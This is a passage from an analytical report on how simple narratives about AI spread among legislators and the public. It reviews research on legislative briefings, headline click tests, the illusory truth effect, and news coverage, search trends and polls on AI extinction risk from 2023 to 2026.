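Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, measured state legislators' support for a policy rather than their clicks. In late 2019, they tested messages in favour of public investment in childcare, including narratives built around shared values, against no message. They found that the narratives, which they had expected to help, could reduce legislators' support.

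This was surprising because the same researchers had found the opposite among the general public, where a narrative about giving every family what it needs increased support for childcare policies, even among the people least inclined to favour them. Winett and colleagues note that the public tends to think about childcare in terms of family needs, while legislators have to consider costs, trade-offs and political consequences. A story about one struggling family may therefore make a legislator wonder who will pay.

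Childcare is an older political issue than AI, and many legislators already had a position on it, so their reaction does not show that stories about AI will backfire. But the reaction is a good reason not to treat the clicks in the AI trial as a sign of support, or assume that a message tested on voters will have the same effect on legislators.

### Whether office brings expertise

Legislators might resist a misleading story if their work made them better judges of policy. Zelizer, Kirkland and Dorssom (2025), in *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, tested this by asking legislators and a large sample of the public how policy proposals would affect government finances, then giving them expert research on the subject.

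The legislators' first answers were inaccurate and biased. The research made their beliefs more accurate and more consistent with their positions on the proposals. But the legislators largely resembled the public in how much they knew, how much they learned and how far they used this information to evaluate a proposal. If legislators have no special insight into public spending, which they vote on constantly, they are unlikely to have much insight into AI.

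However, legislators did appear to rely on accurate beliefs by the time they voted on bills. Zelizer, Kirkland and Dorssom credit the institution for this, since the legislators had shown no superior expertise or reasoning. Before a vote, a bill usually passes through committees and staff, who may catch mistakes that a single member would miss. On this evidence, legislators are about as vulnerable as anyone else to a simple story when they first hear it, but they have more chances to be corrected before acting on it.

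The legislative process may be less able to correct mistakes about AI than mistakes about other subjects. Staff can estimate what a tax credit will cost, and a committee can check their arithmetic, but nobody can check the main predictions about advanced AI in this way. The process could correct a false claim about what a bill says without correcting a mistaken story about AI.

In 2022, Joshua Kertzer compared how 162 experimental treatments affected ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. He found a reliable difference between the two groups in only 19 cases. This seems to suggest that campaigners can test a message on the public and expect similar results with legislators.

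Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the overall result but found a problem with this conclusion. They set aside 23 treatments that were placebos or otherwise unsuitable. Of the remaining 139, only 28 had a statistically significant effect on the public and 30 on elites. Two groups that both ignore a message will look alike, even if they would react very differently to a message that affected them.

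Among the 30 treatments that affected elites, the two groups differed reliably in 19. This probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting experiments with large effects on elites also selects those where the effect was large by chance, and the elite samples were often small. Still, finding similar results in 143 of 162 cases is much weaker evidence that officials respond like everyone else than it appears.

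### Briefings and colleagues

The best evidence that information changes what legislators do comes from a trial of staff briefings, reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018). Zelizer worked with a staffer for the veterans caucus in a state legislature, who met legislators one at a time and gave them nonpartisan, technical research on randomly selected bills about veterans. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that about 75 legislators took part and that each received briefings on four of 16 bills. Every legislator had some bills with a briefing and some without, so differences between legislators in character or party could not explain the result.

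Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had received a briefing on it. For example, if they would normally have cosponsored 10% of the bills, they would have cosponsored 16% after briefings. Cosponsoring a bill means publicly adding one's name to it, which has political consequences, unlike a click.

Legislators evidently paid attention to the content of the research, rather than simply supporting whatever someone brought to their attention. Most of the briefings were favourable, but one criticised a bill because of a flaw in its drafting, and legislators who received it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it.

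But the briefings persuaded only legislators who were already inclined to support a bill. Similarly, easy wording made students more receptive only to texts they already agreed with. A careful briefing on AI might therefore mostly persuade legislators who already wanted to hear its conclusion, and do little to change the minds of those who like a simpler story. Bills to help veterans are also less divisive than most, and the staffer worked for a caucus the legislators belonged to. A briefing from an AI company or a group campaigning for a pause would probably meet more suspicion.

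Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), added experiments on colleagues and group discussion. Legislators often take cues, meaning they follow a trusted colleague's position instead of studying a bill themselves. Zelizer found that cues determined far more positions than earlier studies had suggested. A briefing and a cue together raised support by more than the sum of their separate effects.

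He describes this as responsiveness to repeated messaging, but it may not be the illusory truth effect. A colleague who supports a bill after a briefing gives the legislator new evidence that the bill is sound, or at least politically safe. To separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to compare legislators who hear an argument twice from the same staffer with legislators who hear it once from the staffer and once from a colleague. Either way, a campaigner may gain more by convincing one respected member than by sending everybody another email.

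### When a party takes a position

A legislator can judge an AI bill by checking where their party stands, without believing any story about AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how this began to happen in state legislatures before ChatGPT. They invited 7,355 legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded (about 2%). They also examined four AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

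The parties gave similar answers about AI's risks in general. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, rather than something that would not be too difficult to address. They disagreed more about specific uses. The table shows how many thought the risks of each use outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
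|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Automation of labour | 30% | 18% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 12-point gap on labour could easily be due to chance. The gaps on weapons and policing are too large for that. The parties disagreed about both subjects long before anyone proposed using AI for them.

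Legislators in Idaho replaced a story that triggered this kind of disagreement. In 2019, the state considered a bill on software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first warned that the software could introduce racial bias, but opponents disputed this. The supporters then argued mainly that the software was a "black box" and that nobody could see how much weight it gave to each factor. They dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

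Both stories were short and easy to understand. The second had the advantage that neither party had a settled view on black boxes. But the bill it was used to support was weaker and might have passed whatever its supporters said. It also had an organised backer, the American Bail Coalition, whose members insure bail and stand to lose business if courts release more defendants without it. The coalition's director helped draft and amend the bill.

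The other cases have similar complications. In 2019, Illinois passed a bipartisan law requiring employers to tell job applicants if AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. The amendment raised a more divisive subject, but it also gave businesses more work.

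In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics gave evidence for the facial recognition bill and none for the insurance bill, which ten insurance associations had opposed or asked to change radically. Any of these differences could explain the votes. All four measures became law, so the cases cannot show how often a party's position stops an AI bill.

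Jacobson and colleagues suggest that a vague description of the problem can help a first bill pass, because it gives neither party much to oppose. Hendrycks kept the 2023 statement on extinction short for much the same reason. But agreement may not last once somebody has to decide what companies must do. In the survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38% of Republicans.

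National politicians may make party cues stronger. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians when setting priorities, and that politically engaged partisans in their states have the most influence. When Trump calls warnings about AI a hoax, a Republican state legislator hears a claim about AI and also learns where the head of their party stands. The party's position is simpler than any story about AI, and the legislator can use it without deciding whether the claim is true.

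### Lawmaking in a hurry

In 1971, the Texas House of Representatives unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control and applied psychology". Zelizer recounts that the resolution's sponsor meant it as a prank on colleagues who did not read what they voted for.

The resolution had no practical effect, but legislators also complain about how little time they get for important bills. Zelizer quotes Senator Jon Tester, who said in 2017 that he had received a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. Tester was in the opposition, and Zelizer points out that politicians tend to object to haste when they dislike the bill. Some errors are harder to dismiss as posturing. West Virginia's legislators, for example, passed the wrong version of a bill and gave teachers a larger raise than they had intended.

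Haste also weakens the process that seems to protect legislators from their own lack of expertise. News From The States reports that committee chairs in Kansas have increasingly held hearings immediately after a bill's introduction, sometimes before staff can estimate its cost. In those cases, staff send a standard note saying they expect a fiscal impact and will provide the figure later. The missing figure can matter a great deal. Whether a tax credit is refundable, for example, can change a bill's cost by hundreds of millions of dollars. Members at such a hearing have no cost estimate to check the advocates' account against.

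Some legislators now save time by asking a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes examples from South Dakota, which has the smallest legislative staff of any state, according to the head of its Legislative Research Council. Representative Al Novstrup, who helps run amusement parks, told the House in February that he was "not qualified" to judge a bill on off-label drugs, then read out parts of an AI-generated summary. Senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out what other states did about people who fail to report a suicide threat, and she used AI summaries to work out where to look.

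Hulse's use seems the safer of the two because she could then read the laws themselves. The council's head, John McCullough, learned why that matters when an AI tool he had asked about an obscure legislative issue cited a nonexistent South Dakota law. When he objected, it attributed the law to North Dakota, which had no such law either.

Representative Kent Roe, who runs all his draft bills through the chatbot Grok, has a test for this kind of error. He asks the same question ten times and trusts the result if about nine of the answers are similar. The test may catch random inventions, but it would not catch a popular misconception, because all ten answers come from the same model and an error from its training could appear in every one. Ten people who had each looked into the question separately would be unlikely to make the same mistake. If a simple story about AI is widespread in a model's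 training text, asking again will make the story more familiar without checking whether it is true.

Hult's report covers one state and a handful of legislators who were willing to talk, so it does not show how common these habits are. It also does not show that chatbots have changed any votes. Several of the bills in the report failed, and the members Hult interviewed were mostly confident that staff review and repeated votes would remove errors. Senator Liz Larson was less sure, and said that standards of rigour had fallen within a year. Without a comparison between legislators who use chatbots and similar ones who do not, we cannot tell whether the tools make them more or less dependent on simple stories, since a legislator with no staff might otherwise have relied on a lobbyist.

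AI can also affect what legislators think their voters want. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers sent about 7,000 state legislators more than 32,000 messages that appeared to come from constituents. Legislators replied to 17.3% of the messages written by people and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Brookings reports that there was no difference on three of the six policy issues. A reply does not prove that an office thought a person wrote the message, since staff may answer messages they have doubts about. But the experiment dates from 2020, and later models write much better. An office that judges public concern about AI by the number of messages it receives could mistake one campaigner using a language model for hundreds of worried voters.

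## Headline trials and repetition in daily life

The researchers who emailed state legislators could count how many offices clicked on a story about AI. News websites can count clicks from millions of readers, and some routinely use those counts to test headlines. Nobody pays these readers to read, and other stories on the same page compete for their attention. A few psychologists have also studied repetition outside the laboratory by sending claims to people's phones.

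### Simple headlines get slightly more clicks

In an A/B test, a website randomly shows visitors different headlines for the same story and compares their click-through rates, the share of people shown each headline who click on it. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, analysed more than 30,000 of these tests. The Washington Post ran 7,371 of them in 2021 and 2022. Upworthy, a site known for uplifting stories and attention-grabbing headlines, ran the other 22,664 from 2013 to 2015.

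Shulman and colleagues scored each headline on a simplicity index. A headline scored higher if it used more everyday words, had a less formal style, contained fewer characters and was more readable. They measured readability with the Flesch formula:

$$206.8 - 1.015\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

"AI could kill us all" has five words and six syllables, and scores about 100 on the index. "Advanced AI endangers human survival" also has five words but twelve syllables, and scores about −1. Both tell almost the same story with the same single cause, so the index measures how easy the wording is, not how simple the story's structure is.

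Shulman and colleagues compared the simplest headline in each test with the most complex one. The simplest headline's advantage in clicks tended to be larger when the gap in simplicity was larger, but the correlation was only 0.055 at the Post and 0.022 at Upworthy. If both gaps followed bell curves, a Post test with an above-average gap in simplicity would also have an above-average gap in clicks about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The figure for Upworthy would be about 51%.

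Shortness was not the reason. The number of characters made no reliable difference at the Post, and longer headlines did better at Upworthy.

The websites randomly assigned readers to headlines, but the headlines may have differed in more than simplicity. An editor who wrote a plainer headline may also have chosen a more interesting angle. The results held when Shulman and colleagues controlled for the headlines' content, but such controls can miss differences that a reader would notice.

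### General readers and professional writers

To find out why simple headlines got more clicks, Shulman and colleagues showed 524 online workers ten headlines and asked which story they would read. The list mixed control headlines with test headlines, which were simple for some participants and complex for others. About 69% of those who saw the simple versions chose a test headline, compared with 44% of those who saw the complex versions.

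Participants then saw three-word phrases and said whether each had appeared in the headlines. Those who had read the simple versions scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who had read the complex ones. Assuming no tendency to favour "yes" or "no", this corresponds to about 73% correct answers for the simple versions and 66% for the complex ones. Shulman and colleagues conclude that people skip complex headlines and concentrate on simple ones. People may instead read both equally closely but find simple phrases easier to remember.

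The same test gave different results with 249 professional writers, about half of them current or former journalists. They did not prefer the simple headlines or remember them better, though they remembered headlines better overall than the general readers did. They had signed up for a webinar on effective writing, so they may have tried harder than people paid two dollars to take a survey.

The writers also tried to guess which of two Post headlines had won more clicks. They averaged 3.09 correct answers out of six, no better than chance. Shulman and colleagues take this as a sign that journalists misjudge their audience, but they report no guesses from general readers, who might have done just as badly. The memory results are better evidence that people who read carefully for a living may not notice when a headline puts others off. AI researchers who write warnings for the public could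 have the same problem.

### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

The Post had about 70 million visitors a month during the period of the tests. To show why a small effect could matter, Shulman and colleagues imagine that 2.1% of people click on a simple headline and 2.0% on a complex one. If every visitor sees one such headline, the simple version gains

$$70{,}000{,}000\times(0.021-0.020)=70{,}000$$

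readers. Shulman and colleagues assume three stories per visitor, which makes 210,000. These are article views, though, and one person can account for up to three of them. A summary by Harvard's Shorenstein Center nevertheless describes over 200,000 more people reading an article because of a 1% gap. The gap in the example is a tenth of a percentage point, which means 5% more clicks, and the two rates are hypothetical.

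A large audience turns a small difference into a large number of people, but it doesn't make the difference any more decisive. If a simple AI story and a complicated one competed at these rates, the simple one would get

$$\frac{2.1}{2.1+2.0}\approx 51.2\%$$

of the clicks, whether the site had a thousand visitors or 70 million. The extra clicks may also come at the expense of other stories on the page, in which case people would not read more news overall.

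Newsrooms can magnify readers' small preferences. Once the Post's software calculates that one headline is very likely ahead, it shows that headline to everyone. If there is no clear winner after 20 minutes, it picks the one with the highest click-through rate. A headline that is barely ahead can therefore become the only one later readers see. But this helps simple headlines only when they win, and simplicity has only a small effect on whether they do.

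### The fault in the Upworthy archive

A month after Shulman and colleagues published their results, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, warned that 7,004 tests in the Upworthy archive, or 22% of the total, were probably not properly randomised. All of them ran between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The likely cause was a cache, which stores a copy of a web page so the site need not rebuild it for each visitor. It seems to have shown everyone the same headline until the copy expired, and then switched to another. If so, the headlines reached people at different times, and one may have gained clicks only because it ran at a busier or more favourable hour.

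Matias (2024) reports that research teams who had used the archive reran their analyses without the suspect tests and none of their findings changed materially. He gives details for two studies of headline wording, by Robertson and by Gligorić, but not for the study of simplicity.

The fault is unlikely to have created the simplicity result, because a cache has no reason to show simple headlines at better times. But the Upworthy evidence was already weak. In the main statistical model, the effect of simplicity had a test statistic of 2.45 and a $p$-value of 0.014. If the suspect tests make up 22% of the sample and the remaining tests show the same effect, leaving them out would reduce the statistic to about

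$$2.45\times\sqrt{0.78}\approx 2.16$$

and raise the $p$-value to about 0.03. A slightly smaller effect in the remaining tests could make the result unreliable. The fault does not affect the Post's tests, which provide the stronger evidence anyway.

### Negative words matter more than simple ones

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used 12,448 of the Upworthy tests to study emotional words. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or about 320 more clicks for every million people who saw the headline.

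The same analysis also measured complexity by the use of long words and sentences. The table compares how much the odds of a click changed when each feature increased by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| More words | +4.0% |
| More negative words | +1.5% |
| More positive words | −0.8% |
| Greater complexity | −0.4% |

Negativity had nearly four times as much effect as simplicity. When Robertson and colleagues let the effect of emotional words vary from one story to another, negativity still mattered, but simplicity no longer had a reliable effect.

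*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result with 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines. Negative words and greater length helped, while the Flesch readability score made no reliable difference. The better headline also tended to contain words like "I", "she" or "his", which suggests that readers like stories about particular people. But a model using all eleven features picked the better headline only 54% of the time, so most of what makes a headline succeed is evidently not in the features that researchers have counted.

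If these results carry over to AI, "AI could kill us all" may attract readers more because it is grim than because its words are short. A story about cures and abundance would be at a disadvantage, however simple it was. This would offset some of what reassuring stories may gain from repetition, since people have to notice a story before they can grow used to it. The hype story may escape the disadvantage because it is reassuring about AI but can use negative words like "hoax" and "scam" about the people who warn of danger.

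Headlines can be negative without being frightening, however. Robertson and colleagues had expected words associated with fear to attract clicks, but these words slightly reduced them, while words associated with sadness increased them. They suggest that fear may matter more when people share stories in public than when they read in private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* supports the idea that negativity also helps stories spread when people share them, but doesn't settle whether fear does. Word counts are also a crude measure of emotion, since a headline about human extinction could be terrifying without containing any word on the researchers' list.

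The Upworthy headlines were mostly about everyday life and entertainment, so they may be a poor guide to news about AI. But Robertson and colleagues found that negative words helped most in stories about government and the economy, which are closer to most AI news.

### A headline can tell too much

A very clear headline can also leave readers with no reason to click. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) tested this with 8,977 Upworthy experiments, measuring how concrete each headline was with word ratings in which "tomato" scores high and "idea" scores low. A more concrete headline got more clicks when the competing headlines for a story were vague, but fewer when they were already concrete. Readers seem to want enough information to become curious but not so much that they feel they already know the story.

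Clicks are a poor measure of how well a simple story spreads. Someone who sees the headline "AI could end humanity, experts warn" gets nearly the whole extinction story without opening the article. If they scroll past, the website records no click, but they have still seen the claim, and it may seem a little truer the next time they see it.

### Claims by text message

In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel tested whether such encounters change beliefs outside the laboratory. In May 2020, they sent Americans five text messages a day for 15 days. Each message contained a trivia statement, such as the true claim that the goldfish in *Pinocchio* is called Cleo or the false claim that Lima is the capital of Chile. Participants replied by rating how interesting the statement was. On the sixteenth day, 435 people rated how true ten key statements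 were, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The ten statements had appeared different numbers of times. Counting the final survey as one view, participants had seen some of them once and others 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Each doubling raised the average rating by about 0.25 points, so a statement seen 16 times gained about one point over a new one. (Fazio and colleagues describe the 0.25 as the gain for each unit of the natural logarithm, which would make the total 0.7 points, but they coded their data so that one unit was one doubling.)

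Repetition made true and false statements seem truer by the same amount. True statements scored 0.93 points higher on average, so a false statement seen 16 times seemed about as true as a true one that participants had never seen. There were only five statements of each kind, so the size of this gap may depend on the statements chosen.

The gain was still growing at 16 views, whereas in Hassan and Barber's laboratory experiments it had almost stopped after nine views in a single sitting. Spreading out the repetitions may prolong the gain, but Fazio and colleagues found no reliable difference between statements sent every day and statements sent every few days. However, participants had seen the daily statements more recently, which could have hidden an advantage of spacing.

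To explain why later repetitions added less, Fazio and colleagues compared two models of memory. In both, each reading leaves an imperfect copy of the statement in memory, and a statement feels familiar when it matches many stored copies. In the first model, every reading stores 60% of the statement's features. This model did not reproduce the results. In the second model, the share stored, $L$, falls as the statement becomes more familiar:

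$$L = 0.6 - S\times I$$

where $I$ is how familiar the statement already is and $S$ is a constant estimated from the data. The second model fitted far better. As Fazio and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that memory works this way, but it is plausible that people pay less attention to a claim they have seen before. If so, people may hardly take in the tenth repetition of a slogan about AI.

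Only 25 participants said they had looked up any of the statements. This isn't surprising for a statement about a cartoon goldfish, and the final survey asked people not to look up answers. People might check a claim more often if their job depended on it.

The text-message experiment on corporate wrongdoing by Pillai and colleagues, described earlier, shows that the effect in daily life extends beyond trivia. The loss of outrage was small. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how unethical the wrongdoing was, the 607 participants rated it 80.9 in new headlines and 79.4 in repeated ones.

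Both experiments paid people to read and answer every message. Fazio and colleagues point out that a text message is more like a WhatsApp message than a post in a social media feed, which people can scroll past. Neither experiment used real advertising, whose audience knows that somebody is trying to sell them something. Fazio and colleagues cite an older field test in which true and false trivia on campus posters became more believable. But that test repeated only two statements, and nobody knew how often each student had looked at the posters.

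They also cite a study in which belief in the false rumour that Barack Obama is a Muslim rose as the rumour circulated more. The rumour's spread is closer to how stories about AI spread, but the finding was a correlation, and people who already believed the rumour may have been the ones circulating it.

### Readers who choose, compare and talk

The headline tests let people choose among competing stories but did not measure what they believed. The text-message experiments did measure belief, but participants could not choose what to read and were sent no competing claims. Neither shows whether a simpler story about AI persuades more people when they can ignore it, read competing stories and discuss it with friends.

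One reason is cost. Suppose that a newspaper randomly shows half its visitors an article about AI risk and later surveys everyone. If the article changes its readers' beliefs by 0.28 standard deviations but only 2% of visitors click on it, the average change among all the visitors who could have read it is just 0.0056. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the newspaper would need to survey

$$2\left(\frac{2.8}{0.0056}\right)^2=500{,}000$$

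people in each group. Comparing a simple version with a complicated one would take even more, because both would probably have some effect. The calculation ignores people who are influenced by the headline alone, but their beliefs would probably change less.

A cheaper experiment could adapt the text-message method. For two weeks, participants would receive a daily list of headlines on their phones, including warnings and reassurances about AI, and open only the stories they wanted to read. The researchers would randomly assign each participant easy or hard versions of the warnings and, separately, easy or hard versions of the reassurances. A week after the last list, they would ask about participants' beliefs. To study conversation, they could recruit couples or close colleagues and give some pairs the same versions and others different ones. If talking to someone who has read a different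 version weakens the effect of easy wording, the difference in beliefs between readers of easy and hard versions should be smaller in the mixed pairs.

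## Which AI stories have spread since 2023

Records from newspapers, search engines and pollsters give a fair idea of which AI stories gained coverage, public curiosity and belief after 2023. They give a much poorer idea of why, because outside experiments nobody assigns people their news.

### What the news covered

Extinction makes up only a small part of the news about AI risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined coverage in 27 countries and sorted the risks into six groups. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks and unsafe content. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. The study concludes that news media paid more attention to harms people could already see than to public figures' warnings about superintelligence.

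The study appeared in January 2025, so it covers none of the events of 2026. Because it counted only negative effects, it cannot be used to compare warnings with reassurances. It also measured coverage rather than readership, and one front page about extinction may reach more people than ten local reports about biased hiring software.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, also included hopeful stories. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. Their software placed words used in similar contexts close together in a many-dimensional space, then looked for clusters of related words, which the researchers labelled by hand. They labelled one cluster existential risk, and the words nearest its centre included "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out".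 Other clusters concerned job replacement, mental health, cancer, surgery and the rise of China.

Most of the seven stories in this report therefore had a recognisable vocabulary by mid-2024, but a list of clusters doesn't rank the stories by popularity. The tweets also end on 20 April 2023, almost six weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so they can't show how the statement affected discussion on Twitter.

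Stories about AI's dangers and its benefits can spread at the same time. Anthis and colleagues cite an earlier study of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for its use in health care. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) looked at how the news, the research press, TikTok and Reddit portrayed language models in health. The risks mentioned most often were to the information people rely on, and these mentions became more common over time. Explanations that these models generate their answers remained extremely rare.

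### How a warning can lose its second half

Anthis and colleagues also interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Many simplified their work when describing it to other people. One woman told her family that she sells data. When discussing morality, participants tended to talk about either the benefits of AI or its risks, seldom both. One software engineer said that words like "catastrophic" make him switch off completely.

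The researchers suggest that simplifying a warning can reverse its effect. A campaigner might argue that superintelligence is coming, so governments need to regulate the industry strictly. If people repeat only the first half, investors may hear an opportunity. As an example, the researchers cite Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for slowing AI down, played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

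This is a useful warning for campaigners who count repetition as success, but the evidence for it is weak. Altman's remark is one founder's account of his own company's origins. The researchers found their interviewees, who were professionals, through LinkedIn, and Anthis and colleagues say their study cannot establish what causes a story to spread or what effects it then has.

### What people posted

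Reddit has some of the best records of ordinary conversation. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) searched for posts about AI on r/teenagers. Such posts made up 0.43% of the forum's total from 2023 to 2025 and 1.08% from January to July 2026.

That overstates the growth, because the total number of posts in the data fell from about 60,000 a month to about 40,000. Posts about AI rose from an average of 259 a month to 430, an increase of two-thirds. They had already reached about 400 a month by the middle of 2025, so much of the rise came before the incidents of 2026. A keyword search also doesn't separate posts expressing a fear of extinction from jokes about homework.

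*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) looked more closely at Reddit posts about harm from AI and found three patterns. Anxiety about the privacy and security of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, accelerated rapidly. Complaints about employers adopting AI too early grew steadily. Grief over discontinued AI companions came in bursts, which the study ties to particular model releases and updates. This timing suggests that many people were writing about something that had just happened to them. Their complaints could therefore spread without anyone first simplifying an expert's argument.

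Repetition seems to matter in some of these discussions too. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found users supporting their fears with phrases such as "check the discussion" and "see what others are saying", and argues that concern becomes more salient as it circulates. This is the closest everyday evidence to the familiarity effect in the laboratory, but it has another possible explanation. A user who sees many people reporting the same problem learns something about how common it is.

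The same posts also fit poorly with a preference for stories with few causes. Users often listed several consequences, such as the death of traditional websites, doubts about historical facts and invented local news. Each item may be simple, but together they make a long and varied argument.

### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends to compare worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were few even then. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them.

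Searches for "AI suicide" rose three times after news of a death: in April 2023 (a Belgian man), October 2024 (Sewell Setzer) and August 2025 (Adam Raine). The last rise mattered most for policy because searches for "AI regulation" rose with it, after staying near zero throughout the earlier warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as a sign that a story about a child can create a demand for laws that the extinction warnings did not.

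Google Trends sets the highest point in a comparison to 100 and scales everything else to match, so its graphs do not show the number of searches. If "AI suicide" had 50,000 searches at its peak and "AI extinction" never had more than 500, "AI extinction" would never rise above 1 on a shared graph. Its line would look flat even if its searches had increased tenfold. On its own graph, "AI extinction" does show growing interest from a very low base.

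Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly in August 2025, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the suicide news. But they date the rise to the middle of the month and the prominent suicide coverage to the end, so the connection may be weaker than they suggest. Their explanation for the searches about regulation is more plausible, though some of those people may have been following officials instead, since the National Association of Attorneys General wrote to AI companies about chatbots that year. The data stop in September 2025, too early to show whether the interest lasted.

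Searches indicate curiosity rather than belief. A student writing an essay and a sceptic looking for something to mock may type the same words as a frightened parent, while somebody who is already convinced may have no reason to search. In June 2023, hardly anyone was looking up "AI extinction", yet most Americans polled agreed with the extinction statement.

The contrast also cannot show that the simpler story won. The story of a named boy and a chatbot is simple partly because it has a clear actor and one outcome, but it also involved a real death, a grieving family and a lawsuit. The extinction statement was even shorter, but it described something that had not happened.

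### Polls from 2023 to 2026

Polls come closer to measuring belief, but pollsters keep changing the question. YouGov has come closest to repeating one about extinction. According to Rethink Priorities, YouGov found in April 2023 that 44% of Americans thought AI was very likely (17%) or somewhat likely (27%) to cause human extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

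If the first survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on this nine-point rise would be about four points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The change in wording is a more serious problem, because some people may think AI could destroy humanity, in the sense of ruining civilisation, without killing everyone.

A Rethink Priorities poll from April 2023 shows how much wording can matter. It asked about extinction from AI within 50 years, and only 22% thought this was at least moderately likely. YouGov's figure that month was 44%, and the gap between the two polls is more than twice as large as the rise between YouGov's two surveys.

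By September 2026 the figures were higher again. In the Politico survey mentioned earlier, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

| Date | Pollster | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat likely to cause extinction | 44% |
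| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that it might end the human race | 46% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | Very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| September 2026 | Public First for Politico | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

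The extinction story has probably gained believers since 2023, but the size of the gain is much less certain. People can easily agree that they are "concerned about a potential threat," and "moderate risk" may mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. The majority in the headline of the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) includes those moderate answers, and without them the figure is 37%.

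The story that people will lose control of AI had majority support before 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about it held steady at around 60% in polls from 2023 to mid-2025. In the Yahoo News survey, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. So when CBS News found in September 2026 that people worried about AI acting on its own, that worry may already have been common.

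Opinion on whether AI does more harm than good depends even more on the starting point. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. A Monmouth University poll from early that year found that only 9% expected more good and 41% expected more harm. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of films.

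In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 11% called AI's effect on society positive and 39% negative. Optimism appears to have collapsed when compared with the first of the 2023 polls, but to have barely changed when compared with Monmouth's.

Belief in the extinction story seems to have grown more than its salience, and most people still do not appear to vote on it. In April 2023, 72% of Americans worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. These questions measure worry and relative danger, which are not quite the same as political importance, but AI also ranked low among public problems in 2025 and was still well behind living costs shortly before the 2026 midterms.

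### Before and after the summer of 2026

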